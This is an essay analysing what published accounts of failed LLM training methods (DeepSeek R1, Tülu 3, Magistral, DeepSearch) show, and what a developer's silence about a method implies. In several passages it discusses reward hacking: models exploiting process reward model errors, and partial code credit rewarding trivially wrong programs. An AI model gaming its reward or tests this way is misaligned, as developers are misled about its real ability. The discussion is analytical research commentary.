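The simplest reason to publish results on dropped methods is that other developers could stop repeating the same experiments. TAIRC adds that a record of failures shows where a claim stops being true, and that a company's own staff may need the record because people leave and private notes get lost. It also predicts that researchers will define their claims more carefully and choose stronger baselines if they know the result will be published whether or not the method works.

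Some psychology journals have tested a version of this last idea. For a Registered Report, the journal decides whether to publish a study based on its question and methods, before anyone knows the result. TAIRC cites a comparison in which 96% of ordinary papers supported their hypothesis, compared with 44% of Registered Reports. Researchers may choose this format for less likely hypotheses, which would explain some of the gap. AI companies don't depend on journals to announce their models, so journals have less power to change what those companies report.

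TAIRC would delay or restrict a report that exposed a security weakness, contained private data or broke a licence, and it says teams should check their code and baselines before publishing failures. It warns against using contracts as a general excuse for silence. These exceptions are reasonable for tests of finished models, but they don't address the main objection to publishing failed training methods, that the company pays for the experiment and its competitors benefit.

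If developers may publish only failures that they have investigated thoroughly, most will publish none. Yet even a one-line note that a developer tried a method and dropped it is some evidence against the method. In the example of 100 methods, only four of the 68 that developers dropped were better, or about 6%, compared with 20% of all the methods. But readers might mistake such a note for proof, and a good method could get a bad name after one careless test.

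Singh and colleagues propose that Chatbot Arena, a public ranking, publish the score of every model a company submits, including private ones, and let each company test no more than about three variants at a time. Organisers of public rankings can enforce such rules because they run the tests, but they have no similar control over experiments inside a company.

Akcigit and Liu considered a scheme that pays firms to report their dead ends. Firms can't easily sell this information to each other, because a buyer has to see it to judge its value and then has no reason to pay. Instead, a neutral third party holds deposits from both firms and pays a firm that reports a dead end out of its rival's deposit. If the safe project has a net return of $10 million, paying $4.7 million to the weaker firm and $1.8 million to the stronger one is enough to make both report at once, which recovers about $22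 million of lost value. They present the scheme as a theoretical exercise, and it works only if a firm can prove that a project is a dead end. A drug company could do this with data showing that a compound is toxic, but if an AI developer handed over the records of a failed training run, its rival might reasonably suspect that the run would have worked with better settings.

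## What does a published account of a failed attempt show?

DeepSeek has voluntarily described its failures in developing R1, as have the Allen Institute for Tülu 3 and the French company Mistral for its reasoning model Magistral. These accounts are worth reading, but most establish only that one attempt didn't produce enough benefit to justify the resources it used. The method may still work in a later attempt. Reinforcement learning from a base model failed in DeepSeek's first trials, but DeepSeek later used it to train R1-Zero.

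### Process reward models at DeepSeek

If a model makes its only mistake in the eighth step of a ten-step solution, an outcome reward marks the whole solution wrong. A process reward model (PRM) could score the first seven steps as correct and the eighth as wrong, which gives much more information about what to change.

DeepSeek considers this a reasonable idea. But in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it lists three limitations that may stop PRMs from succeeding in practice:

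1. In general reasoning, it is hard to define what counts as one small step.
2. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct. Labels from other models may be poor, and people can't label enough steps by hand.
3. A model trained against a PRM learns to exploit the PRM's mistakes, which is called reward hacking. Retraining the PRM to correct them takes more compute and complicates the whole training process.

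Defining and labelling steps is harder for some tasks than for others. The lines of a formal proof are natural steps, and software can check each one, but an argument about history has neither advantage.

Reward hacking is DeepSeek's most serious objection to PRMs, because DeepSeek calls it inevitable. To support this, the company cites earlier research on reward models but describes no case in which R1 exploited a PRM. It also managed the same risk elsewhere in the project. R1's second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps, and *DeepSeek-R1* explains that preference-based rewards were used only in the last 400 because longer training with them may lead to reward hacking. A developer can therefore get some use from an exploitable reward model by limiting how long the training relies on it.

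DeepSeek still thought PRMs were good at ranking several finished answers and at helping to guide a search. Both uses are safer than training a model on a PRM's scores. A PRM that picks the best of ten answers will sometimes pick one it overrates, but the model that wrote the answers isn't trained on that mistake.

DeepSeek concluded that a PRM's advantages in its large-scale RL experiments were limited compared with the computing it added. For R1's mathematics and programming tasks, a program could already check the final answers with little computing. On tasks without such a checker, the same PRM might have been worth the extra computing.

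### Tree search at DeepSeek

DeepSeek also tried Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), hoping that the model would make better use of extra computing when it answered a question. The inspiration came from AlphaGo and AlphaZero, programs that learned to play board games by combining search with a value model. DeepSeek's procedure was:

1. Prompt the model to mark the steps of its reasoning with tags, so that the search has places to branch.
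2. Search for answers to a set of questions, using a value model trained beforehand to judge which partial solutions look promising.
3. Train both the main model and the value model on the questions and the answers the search found.
4. Repeat the search with the improved models.

One obstacle was the number of possible solutions. Even if a search considers only four versions of each step, a 20-step solution has about 1.1 trillion possible paths. DeepSeek limited how far the search could extend each point in the tree, but the model could then get stuck on a path that was better than those nearby, even though better paths existed elsewhere.

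The value model was the other obstacle. It guides every step of the search, so its mistakes lead to worse answers, and both models then train on those answers. AlphaGo improved because its value model kept getting better. DeepSeek found it hard to train a value model that could judge unfinished reasoning in enough detail, so the cycle of search and training didn't produce the same steady improvement.

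As with PRMs, DeepSeek saw a narrower use for MCTS, which can improve a model's answers during inference if it has a value model trained in advance. Using the search to improve the model itself over repeated rounds remained "a significant challenge".

### What DeepSeek left out

DeepSeek opens its account by warning that the failures don't mean these approaches can't produce effective reasoning models. The warning is justified, because the account is about a page long and omits the scores for both methods, the size of the models, the amount of computing and the number of settings DeepSeek tried. Nobody could repeat the experiments from this description, or tell whether DeepSeek spent a week or several months on them.

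The timing is also unclear. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, points out that DeepSeek doesn't say whether the attempts came before or after R1-Zero. DeepSeek places them early in the R1 project, when it also tried ordinary RL with outcome rewards on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters, without success. If DeepSeek tested PRMs and tree search on the same models, the models may have been the problem.

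After OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, many researchers explored tree search as a way to get similar results. R1 showed that a developer could build a strong reasoning model without tree search or a process reward model (PRM). Its success shows that neither method is necessary, but it is much weaker evidence that they don't work, because an unnecessary method can still improve a model.

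### Tülu 3

Tülu 3 gives more detail about two methods its developers left out of their recipe. One was online DPO, in which the model learns from answer pairs produced during training instead of a fixed set. The model writes two answers, a reward model picks the better one, and the model trains on that pair before writing more.

The developers trained a reward model on about 82,000 preference pairs and then on more pairs about mathematics. They ran 200,000 episodes of online DPO on mathematics problems, starting from a Tülu 3 model already trained with DPO. The model improved little or not at all on GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, and got worse on MATH. They tried changing the sampling temperature and the penalty for moving away from the starting model, but this didn't help enough for them to continue.

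In this account, the developers report what they trained on, for how long, and whether scores rose or fell. Several explanations for the result remain possible. For example, the reward model may have scored mathematics answers poorly, or the earlier DPO stage may have left little for a second one to improve. The developers suggested trying other ways of sampling answers or a different reward model, and said they hadn't explored the method extensively.

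They also tried rejection sampling on the prompts in their SFT data and used the rejected answers in preference pairs. The gains were minimal for the computing required. Yet Meta had used six rounds of rejection sampling for Llama 3, and other large developers had also adopted it.

Both choices may have been right. Tülu 3 reports that the method needs a strong judge and that publicly available models struggled to pick the best answer, whereas Meta had extensive human feedback to train its reward model on. Tülu 3's results also improved a lot when the judge could choose the original answer as well as the new ones, which suggests that the new answers were often worse than those already in the data. A developer with a better judge or weaker original data could reasonably expect a larger gain.

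### Magistral

Mistral went further and published comparisons for some of its failures. In one experiment, it tried giving partial credit for code. The usual reward for a competition problem is 1 if the model's program passes every test and 0 otherwise. On a hard problem, all the programs in a group may fail and get the same reward. Such groups provide no training signal for GRPO, so Mistral discards them. With partial credit, a program that passes eight of ten tests gets 0.8, so fewer groups end in a tie.

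Mistral trained a 24-billion-parameter model for 250 steps with and without partial credit for programs that pass only some of the tests. Partial credit cut discarded data to about a third and made training faster, but the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. Mistral suspects that partial credit rewards wrong solutions. For example, a program that always prints "no" might pass half the tests without solving the problem.

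Mistral's comparison is better evidence than DeepSeek's account, because Mistral changed the reward and kept the model and the number of steps the same. But each step takes more computing with all-or-nothing rewards, because the model has to write more answers to replace those that Mistral discards. With the same amount of computing, the model with partial credit could have trained for more steps and perhaps closed the 2% gap.

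Mistral's experiments with entropy show how much a failure can depend on the data. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. If it falls too low, the model keeps writing much the same answer and stops finding better ones. Developers often try to prevent this with an entropy bonus, an extra reward for spreading probability more evenly.

Mistral tested an entropy bonus of the same size on two datasets, using a 3-billion-parameter model. Entropy fell despite the bonus when the data was only mathematics, but rose far too high when the data combined mathematics and code. A developer that tested only one of these datasets would have concluded that the bonus was too weak or too strong, depending on which it used.

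Mistral found it simpler to raise the limit on how much one training step can increase a token's probability, as DAPO does. This kept entropy higher on the mathematics data and let it fall on the mixture. Mistral also tried a penalty for moving away from a running average of the model's earlier weights, but adjusting the limit was easier, so Mistral may have abandoned a penalty that worked well enough.

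### Why an attempt fails

These accounts contain at least five explanations for a failure besides a bad idea:

| Cause | Example | What might reverse the result |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | The models available to judge Tülu 3's answers struggled to pick the best one | A stronger judge |
| Tuning | PPO did badly on long reasoning with λ = 0.95 | A higher λ |
| Scale | RL failed on DeepSeek's smaller models | A larger model |
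| Data | Mistral's entropy bonus was too weak for one dataset and too strong for another | A different bonus for each dataset |
| A cheaper rival | DeepSeek could check answers without a PRM | A task with no reliable checker |

A developer would have to rule out all of these to show that the idea itself is bad, and none of the three developers claims to have done so.

The care a developer takes therefore has a large effect on what its failure can show. Suppose again that 20 of 100 new methods are better than the ones they would replace. Suppose a good method succeeds in a trial only if the code, the settings, the model size and the data all suit it. In a quick trial, each of these is right 80% of the time, so a good method succeeds with a probability of

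0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.41.

About 12 of the 20 good methods then fail. If 76 of the other 80 also fail, a method that failed still has a 12 in 88 chance of being good, or roughly 14%, which is not much lower than the 20% before the trial.

If the developer works more carefully and gets each condition right 95% of the time, a good method succeeds 81% of the time, so only about four of the 20 fail. A failed method then has about a 5% chance of being good. These numbers are invented, and the four conditions wouldn't be independent in practice, but they show why a report of a failure needs to describe the attempt. A reader who knows only that a developer tried a method and dropped it can't tell whether to lower the estimate to 14% or to 5%.

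### R1's failures on small models

DeepSeek's most revealing failure isn't in its section on unsuccessful attempts. It appears among the advice to people who want to reproduce R1.

DeepSeek first applied RL to a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model. Both "consistently failed to yield meaningful improvements" on AIME, its main test. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves and couldn't use the extra length to reason better. DeepSeek then moved to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and RL produced substantial gains.

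If DeepSeek had stopped before that, for lack of compute or patience, it could have truthfully reported that RL from a base model had not improved reasoning. The report might have looked convincing, because two models with different designs had failed in the same way. R1's training method would then have been another that developers tried and dropped.

DeepSeek concludes that success depends heavily on the capacity of the base model, and it recommends testing RL on sufficiently large ones. But another experiment in the same supplement complicates this. DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, for about 10,000 steps and compared it with two models that hadn't learned to reason at length:

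| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | Not given |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B after DeepSeek's RL | 22.3% | 18.1% |

The table uses the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2-Math for comparison, not the base model before RL, so it doesn't show exactly how much RL added. Still, a 7-billion-parameter model did well after RL, so size alone can't explain the earlier failure. Qwen2-Math had been trained on much more mathematics before RL, which may have given RL more correct solutions to reinforce.

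The choice of test may matter too. A weak model solves hardly any AIME problems because they are hard, so RL could have made the first two models better at easier problems without changing their AIME scores much.

DeepSeek also concluded that RL on small models takes enormous computing power and may still not work as well as training them to imitate a stronger model. It trained Qwen2.5-32B with RL for more than 10,000 steps and compared it with the same base model trained to imitate R1's answers. The model trained on R1's answers did significantly better on every benchmark.

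Mistral ran a similar comparison with a 24-billion-parameter model and got a different result:

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating Magistral Medium | 65.4 | 63.4 | 52.2 |
| RL only | 65.8 | 68.8 | 46.4 |
| Imitation, then RL | 70.7 | 68.2 | 55.8 |

RL alone matched imitation on AIME, did better on the science questions in GPQA and did worse at programming. Mistral presents this as contradicting DeepSeek's finding, but the two companies used different teachers. By Mistral's own figures, its teacher, Magistral Medium, scored 73.6% on AIME 2024, and DeepSeek's teacher, R1, scored 79.8%. A small model has less to gain from imitating a weaker teacher, so RL can match imitation more easily. Mistral's result shows that DeepSeek's conclusion doesn't hold for every small model, but DeepSeek could still be right about imitating R1.

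### Tree search after R1

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSearch*, put tree search directly into RL training and got an improvement. Their method works on mathematics problems with known answers:

1. The model writes several versions of the next step and keeps extending them until it reaches final answers or the tree hits a maximum depth.
2. A checker marks each final answer as right or wrong.
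3. If an answer is right, the steps that led to it gain value. If none is right, the system picks the wrong answer the model was most confident about and uses it as an example of what to avoid.
4. The system compares all the unfinished branches in the tree and extends the most promising one, wherever it is.
5. The model trains on the solutions, with a separate score for each step.

Steps near the end of a solution get more of the credit. For step i of a solution with l steps, the weight is

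max(i / l, 0.1).

In a correct solution with 20 steps, step 10 therefore gains 0.5, while step 1 gains the minimum of 0.1.

Building one search tree for a very hard problem took about 18 minutes on average. Wu and colleagues therefore used tree search only for problems that the model solved in fewer than 25% of its attempts, and they saved correct solutions so that the system didn't have to search for them again.

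They started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through 3,000 steps of RL. The table gives the average score on six mathematics tests after different kinds of further training:

| Further training | GPU-hours | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.70 |
| 325 steps of ordinary RL | 326 | 61.78 |
| 1,875 steps of ordinary RL | 1,883 | 62.02 |
| 50 steps with tree search | 330 | 62.95 |

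Each step with tree search took more than six times as much computing as an ordinary step, but the model using tree search still scored 1.2 points higher when total computing was almost equal.

The gain is small, though, at about half a question out of 30 on AIME 2024. Wu and colleagues also compared several versions of their method on the same six tests they use for the final result, so some of the lead may be luck. Their claim of a 72-fold improvement in efficiency over the starting model's training is misleading, because DeepSearch's 330 GPU-hours come on top of the 24,000 it took to train that model.

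The earlier versions are more informative than the final score. The first, a basic combination of tree search and RL, averaged 60.27, 1.4 points below the model it started from. On MATH500, a selection of problems from MATH, the score fell from 92.2 to 87.0. Changing how the system scored steps raised the average to 62.32, and comparing branches across the whole tree raised it to 62.95. If Wu and colleagues had stopped after their first version, they would have reported that tree search makes RL worse.

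DeepSearch's result doesn't contradict DeepSeek's, because DeepSearch avoids the problem that DeepSeek found hardest. DeepSeek relied on a learned value model to judge unfinished solutions, while DeepSearch has no such model and calculates the value of each step from checked final answers. DeepSearch also compares branches across the whole tree, which makes the search less likely to get stuck in one part of it, DeepSeek's other difficulty.

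The settings also differ in other ways. DeepSeek was trying to improve a general reasoning model through repeated rounds of search, while Wu and colleagues added 50 steps to a small mathematics model whose ordinary training had almost stopped helping. The same approach might not be worth the compute for a model the size of R1, which can still improve through ordinary RL. But DeepSeek's account doesn't prove that tree search can't help in training, because it helped Wu and colleagues' model.

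rStar-Math is closer to what DeepSeek attempted. Microsoft researchers published it in January 2025, the same month as the first R1 report. It runs four rounds of tree search and training, with a learned model guiding the search. Its developers reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 58.8% to 90.0% on MATH, although the model also used search while answering to get the higher score.

rStar-Math also differs from DeepSeek's attempt in its details. It works only on mathematics, and each step comes with Python code, so the system can discard steps whose code doesn't run. The model that guides the search learns which of two steps is better, which is easier than giving every step an exact score. So repeated tree search can work when a task has clear steps and some way to check them, but DeepSeek had neither because it wanted a method for reasoning in general.

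### Process rewards after R1

The model that guides rStar-Math is a kind of PRM. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of the work that followed R1, lists it among several attempts to improve process rewards. The survey also describes an approach that needs no explicit labels for each step and lets developers keep updating the PRM during training. According to the survey, this lowers the development cost and reduces reward hacking, two of the problems DeepSeek described.

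The survey gives another reason to be careful about generalizing from a single failure. A reward model can behave differently with different language models, and a more accurate one can produce worse results if it gives most answers similar scores. Suppose one reward model ranks every pair of answers correctly but scores them all between 0.50 and 0.52, while another makes a few mistakes but spreads its scores from 0 to 1. Training may go faster with the second because it separates good answers from bad ones more clearly. A PRM that failed in one recipe might therefore do better with another language model or a different range of scores.

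DeepSearch includes a small test of step-level rewards without a PRM. The model averaged 61.38 when Wu and colleagues gave every step in a solution the same score, based on the final answer, and 61.85 when they scored each step separately. The difference of about half a point is too small to prove much, but this approach has no learned PRM whose mistakes the model could exploit.

DeepSeek later returned to learned rewards for reasoning with DeepSeekMath-V2, a model released in November 2025 that writes mathematical proofs. A program can't grade an ordinary written proof by checking its last line, so DeepSeek trained a language model, the verifier, to find errors in proofs and used its scores as rewards for RL. As the proof writer improved, DeepSeek used extra computing to label harder proofs and trained the verifier on them. The finished model reached gold-medal level on problems from the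 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

DeepSeekMath-V2's verifier scores whole proofs, so it isn't a PRM in the strict sense, and its success doesn't reverse DeepSeek's conclusion about scoring individual steps. But DeepSeek had avoided all neural reward models for reasoning in R1, partly because of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. For DeepSeekMath-V2, it accepted the need for those resources. The obvious difference is that R1 could use a less resource-intensive alternative on problems with short answers, which isn't available for proofs.

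The later results are consistent with most of DeepSeek's original account. Researchers had to find better ways to define steps, check them or update the reward model, which suggests that the obstacles DeepSeek identified were real. The results also confirm its caveat that those obstacles might not be permanent.

### How a cautious report becomes a firm one

Readers often learn of a failure through someone else's summary, and small changes in wording can make it sound more certain. DeepSeek's own wording varies within the January 2025 version of its report, quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*. DeepSeek writes that a neural reward model "may suffer from reward hacking" when it discusses R1-Zero's rewards, but calls the problem inevitable when it discusses PRMs. A summary that quotes only the PRM passage will make reward hacking sound more certain than the report as a whole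 supports.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* explains that DeepSeek dropped PRMs because steps are hard to define and judge, and because of reward hacking. This summary is fair, but it makes the reasons sound more decisive than DeepSeek did. DeepSeek wrote that these limitations "may hinder" a PRM's success, and concluded that the benefits were limited compared with the extra computation. Shortening the summary to "DeepSeek showed that PRMs don't work" would leave out that comparison and the uses DeepSeek thought PRMs were good for.

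Handbooks have to shorten results even more. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) includes a quick-reference chapter for developers. Roitman is less pessimistic about reward hacking than DeepSeek is in its passage on PRMs. He lists it as a common fault with several possible remedies, such as combining reward models or penalising long answers. He also includes PRMs among the ways to rank several solutions, one of the uses DeepSeek supported.

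But the chapter also reduces the choice of training method to a few lines, recommending GRPO if a program can check the answers and PPO if a developer wants the best quality above all else. Readers can't tell from these lines which experiments support the advice or what size of model it applies to. The chapter also gives 0.95 as the default value of λ, the setting with which PPO did badly on long reasoning. A developer who uses that default on a similar task could repeat the failure and report it as new evidence against PPO.

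## What can be inferred when a developer does not mention a method?

Most training methods never come up in a given developer's reports. If a developer usually reports methods of a certain kind but doesn't mention one of them, readers can reasonably infer that the developer doesn't use it. They need separate evidence to conclude that the method doesn't work, because the developer may never have tried it.

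### The argument from silence

Historians often have to decide what a missing record means, and they call an inference from one an argument from silence. In 1874, for example, the English writer Walter Cassels argued that Papias, a second-century bishop, hadn't known the Gospels of Luke and John. His evidence was that Eusebius, a later church historian, doesn't mention Papias referring to either. Cassels thought Eusebius would certainly have mentioned such a reference if he had found one.

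The philosopher Timothy McGrew analysed these arguments with Bayes' rule in "The Argument from Silence" (2014). Silence about a fact is strong evidence against it only if the author would have known the fact and would probably have mentioned it. For a training method, the rule gives

P(used | silent) = p(1 − m) / (p(1 − m) + 1 − p),

where p is the probability, before anyone reads the report, that the developer uses the method, and m is the probability that a developer using it would mention it. The formula assumes that developers never mention methods they don't use. They occasionally do, which makes silence slightly weaker evidence than the formula suggests.

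Suppose 50 of 100 developers use a method, and each user has a 90% chance of mentioning it. Five users then stay silent, along with the 50 developers that don't use it, so a silent developer has a 5 in 55 chance of being a user, or about 9%. If users mention the method only 20% of the time, 40 of them stay silent, and the chance is 40 in 90, or about 44%. The table shows the result for other starting probabilities:

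| Chance that a user mentions the method | Starting at 20% | Starting at 50% | Starting at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2% | 9% | 29% |
| 50% | 11% | 33% | 67% |
| 20% | 17% | 44% | 76% |
| 2% | 20% | 49% | 80% |

McGrew divides m, the probability that a fact would be mentioned in the sources historians have today, into three probabilities: that the author noticed the fact, that the author then recorded it, and that the record survived and reached today's historians. Their product is often surprisingly low. Milstead, in *Religion and Arguments from Silence*, explains that if all three are 90%, silence raises the probability that an event didn't happen from 50% to 79%. If all three are 67%, silence raises it to less than 60%.

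A developer normally knows which methods it used, but it may not know how other companies trained the models whose answers it imitates. Records can also change or disappear. Timbers said in the Interconnects conversation that after releasing R1, DeepSeek added a remark to its V3 paper about training specialists and combining them, which the original version had not mentioned. For most reports, though, the main uncertainty is whether the developer chose to write about the method.

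Historians usually have to guess that probability, because the event they study happened only once. According to *Revisiting the Argument from Silence*, the philosopher John Lange concluded in 1966 that each argument from silence needs its own assessment and that none is conclusive. Readers of training reports are in a slightly better position, because developers publish repeatedly. If outsiders later learn that a developer used ten methods for a model, they can check how many appeared in its report. This check probably overstates the developer's openness, since the methods that came to light may be those it was least concerned to hide.

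### Detailed reports and system cards

The Allen Institute's report on Tülu 3 covers the data, the code and even some methods that didn't work. If its developers had used another full training stage, they would almost certainly have described it. If m, the chance that they would have mentioned it, is 95%, its absence from the report lowers the probability that they used it from 50% to about 5%. For a system card that contains no training details, m is close to zero, so when the card doesn't mention a method such as DPO, the probability that the developer used it stays at about 50%.

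Even a detailed report covers some choices better than others. Timbers noted that GLM-5's developers describe filtering training problems by difficulty and changing the difficulty during training. NVIDIA's Nemotron reports and Microsoft's report on MAI-Thinking-1 cover such choices much less, although other papers show fairly strong gains from them. NVIDIA and Microsoft may also have filtered their problems but considered this too minor to describe. For the same report, m could be 95% for a whole training stage and 30% for a filter. If the report didn't mention a filter, there would still be a 41% chance that the developer used one.

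What a reader can infer also depends on which document they have seen. The abstract of the Kimi K3 report mentions reinforcement learning and no other post-training method, yet Moonshot AI trained the model with nine specialist teachers. An abstract has room for only a few methods, so m is low for nearly every method.

Kimi K2.5, an earlier Moonshot model, gives better grounds for inferring that a developer didn't use a method. Lambert and Timbers found no mention of MOPD in the account of its training stages. When a developer lists its stages in order, readers can expect the list to be complete, so omitting a final stage is stronger evidence of non-use than omitting a detail. Kimi K2.5 also came out in January 2026, the month Xiaomi introduced MOPD, so the probability that Moonshot used it was already low. If that probability was 5% and m was 80%, the lack of any mention lowered it to 1%.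 Most of a reader's confidence that Moonshot didn't use MOPD should therefore come from the date.

Lambert warned against treating these outlines as exact. He said that how developers choose to present a recipe has a big effect on how it looks, and that two recipes might be more alike than their descriptions suggest.

### Silence at second hand

The theologian J. B. Lightfoot pointed out a further weakness in Cassels's argument. Cassels hadn't read Papias. He inferred what Papias didn't know from what Eusebius left out when writing about him. The argument therefore depends on two authors, and McGrew's three probabilities apply to each. Milstead calculates that if all six are 95%, silence still raises the probability that Papias didn't know the Gospels from 50% to 79%. If all six are 60%, that probability barely rises above 50%.

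A method that a developer used can be missing from a summary because the developer didn't report it or because the summary's writer left it out. Lambert and Timbers's written outline of GLM-5 lists its training stages but omits the filtering by difficulty that Timbers described in their conversation. That is reasonable for an outline, but someone who read only the outline might conclude that GLM-5's developers didn't filter by difficulty. Suppose a developer would report a method it used 90% of the time, and a summary would include a reported method 30% of the time. The summary would then mention a method the developer used only 27% of the time. A reader who started with a 50% probability that the developer used the method would lower it to 42% if the summary omitted the method, but to 9% if the original report did.

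### From "not used" to "does not work"

Even if readers were certain that a developer didn't use a method, they would still need to know why. The developer may have tested the method and found something better, but may also have lacked the software or compute to use it, or never considered it.

In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 new methods are better than the methods they would replace. A developer that tests all 100 adopts 16 of the better ones and 16 of the others. If it reports 90% of the methods it adopts, it does not mention the 68 it dropped or about three that it uses. Only about 8% of these 71 methods are better, so learning that the developer did not mention a method lowers the probability that it is better from 20% to about 8%.

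Now suppose the developer reports only 20% of the methods it adopts, or tests only half of the 100, chosen at random:

| | Reports 90% of adopted methods | Reports 20% of adopted methods |
|---|---|---|
| Tests all 100 methods | 8% | 18% |
| Tests 50 of the methods | 15% | 19% |

If a secretive developer tests only half the methods, its silence about a method lowers the probability that the method is effective from 20% to 19%. Silence is useful evidence against a method's effectiveness only if the developer has tested the method and is open about what it uses.

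Readers can judge whether a developer is open from its earlier reports. To judge whether it tested the method, they need a statement that it did, a published comparison, or at least a sign that its researchers knew the method well. For example, DeepSeek's use of MOPD instead of a mixed RL run is some evidence about mixed RL because DeepSeek had used a mixed run in its previous recipe. The omission would be much weaker evidence if the developer had never tried one.

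### Why silence doesn't reveal bad news

In some markets, buyers should be able to infer that a product is bad when its seller doesn't disclose its quality. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom reached this conclusion in separate papers in 1981. Suppose five sellers have products worth 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to buyers. Each seller knows its product's value and can prove it for free. Sellers may stay silent but can't lie.

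1. If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay the average value, 60. The sellers with products worth 80 and 100 do better by proving it.
2. Buyers now know that a silent seller's product is worth 20, 40 or 60, so they pay 40. The seller whose product is worth 60 proves it.
3. A silent seller's product is now worth 20 or 40, so buyers pay 30, and the seller whose product is worth 40 proves it.
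4. Only the worst seller has no reason to speak, and buyers pay it 20.

The same reasoning doesn't justify assuming the worst about a developer that publishes no results for its training methods. That inference would require that a developer with good results would publish them, which depends on conditions that don't hold here.

Publishing helps rivals, so a developer may stay silent even about a good result. Suppose the best product is worth 100, and buyers would pay 60 for any product if every seller stayed silent. If proving the product's worth would cost its seller 55 in lost advantage, the seller would keep only 45, so even the best seller says nothing. Readers then learn nothing from silence, because good and bad developers behave alike. The same loss of advantage helps explain why developers keep failed experiments secret.

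Readers also don't know what a developer has tested. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad news can stay silent if buyers think the sellers may have no news. Suppose half of all sellers have no evidence of what their products are worth. Those products are still worth 60 on average. If sellers who know their products are worth 20 or 40 also stay silent, buyers can't tell the two groups apart and pay a silent seller about 51 instead of 20. Similarly, a developer that publishes no comparison of PPO and GRPO may have found that its chosen method was worse, or may never have run the comparison.

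Finally, few customers choose a model by its training method. They can try the model, look at its test scores and compare prices. A developer therefore loses few sales by keeping its methods secret, and mostly lacks the incentive to disclose that sellers have in Grossman's and Milgrom's models.

Inferring a poor result from an omission works better for test scores than for methods. Suppose a developer publishes its new model's scores on nine of the ten tests that its competitors report. Running the tenth test costs little, publishing the score wouldn't help anyone copy the model, and customers compare scores. A reader therefore has good reason to suspect that the missing score was poor.

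*The Epistemic Weight of Silence* treats silence as a sign of conflict between what a source would like people to believe and the constraints on what it can say, such as the need to be accurate. This explains why a missing test score is more informative than an unmentioned method. A developer would like customers to believe its model is the best on every test, so when it leaves out a score, it probably couldn't truthfully make that claim. It may have no wish to tell anyone whether it used a process reward model, so its silence about that needs no such explanation.

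### text-davinci-002 and RLHF

Readers can also wrongly assume that a developer used a method they already know about. In 2022, many people who studied text-davinci-002, a paid OpenAI model, mistakenly assumed that it had been trained with RLHF. "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF", an essay on the forum LessWrong, attributed the model's mode collapse to that method. Mode collapse means that a model gives nearly the same answer repeatedly when many different answers would do.

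OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) introduced the InstructGPT models and called RLHF "our core technique". In a footnote, OpenAI explained that the InstructGPT models available to customers were updated versions, trained on the same human feedback with a "similar but slightly different training method", which it promised to describe in a later publication. Readers who missed the footnote naturally assumed that the product called InstructGPT used the method in the InstructGPT paper.

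*Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* corrected the original essay's claim that OpenAI had used RLHF for text-davinci-002, after the author heard from several credible sources that it hadn't. The author had talked about the model's behaviour with dozens of people for months, and nobody had objected to the claim. The author thought their silence might have seemed like confirmation, because some of them were presumably in a position to know.

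That is also an argument from silence, and it is weak if the people who know the answer aren't free to give it. Suppose three of the dozens of people knew how OpenAI had trained the model, and each independently had a 10% chance of correcting the mistake. The chance that all three stayed silent would be 73%.

OpenAI then published an index of its models that named the actual method, FeedME, a form of SFT on answers written by people and model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next version, text-davinci-003, did use RLHF. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, published by the training-data supplier Scale, summarises the index in the same way, with SFT for the older model and PPO with a reward model for the newer one.

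The essay's observations about text-davinci-002 were still valid, but they weren't evidence of what RLHF does. The author pointed to other examples in which RLHF seemed to cause mode collapse, so the corrected conclusion was that more than one method can cause it.

Even the index didn't establish what caused the mode collapse. When a reader asked which models had written the highly rated answers, Jan Leike, who co-wrote OpenAI's 2022 announcement, replied that they came from a mix of previously trained models, with probably very few from base models. If OpenAI had trained some of those earlier models with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up mode collapse by imitating their answers. RLHF would then have caused it indirectly, although OpenAI never applied RLHF to text-davinci-002 itself.

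One commenter suggested comparing the original GPT-3 model with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. Outsiders can no longer do that, because OpenAI has withdrawn all three. Michaelov and colleagues point out that research on a closed model can't be repeated once the company retires it. Companies also change models without renaming them. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which the results of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed by as much as 60% between versions within three months in 2023. An outsider trying to connect a model's behaviour with a training method may therefore have the wrong method in mind, be testing the wrong version, or have no model left to test.

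### o1 and the guesses about search

When OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 in September 2024, it wrote that large-scale RL had taught the model to reason at length before answering, and that results improved with more RL and more time to think. It didn't describe the rewards or the algorithm. It also hid the model's full reasoning from users, and gave competitive advantage as one of the reasons for doing so.

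Outsiders had plausible grounds for guessing what OpenAI had not disclosed about o1. In 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* reported that a process reward model trained on about 800,000 human labels picked out correct solutions better than a model that judged only final answers. Noam Brown, who worked on o1, had earlier built poker programs that relied on search. In a tutorial in late 2024, Sasha Rush and Daniel Ritter considered four explanations for o1, including process rewards and a search like AlphaZero's.

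In December 2024 Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote on X that o1 was just a language model trained with RL, and that its successor, o3, took the same approach further. The following month Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, congratulated DeepSeek on R1 and wrote that its researchers had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

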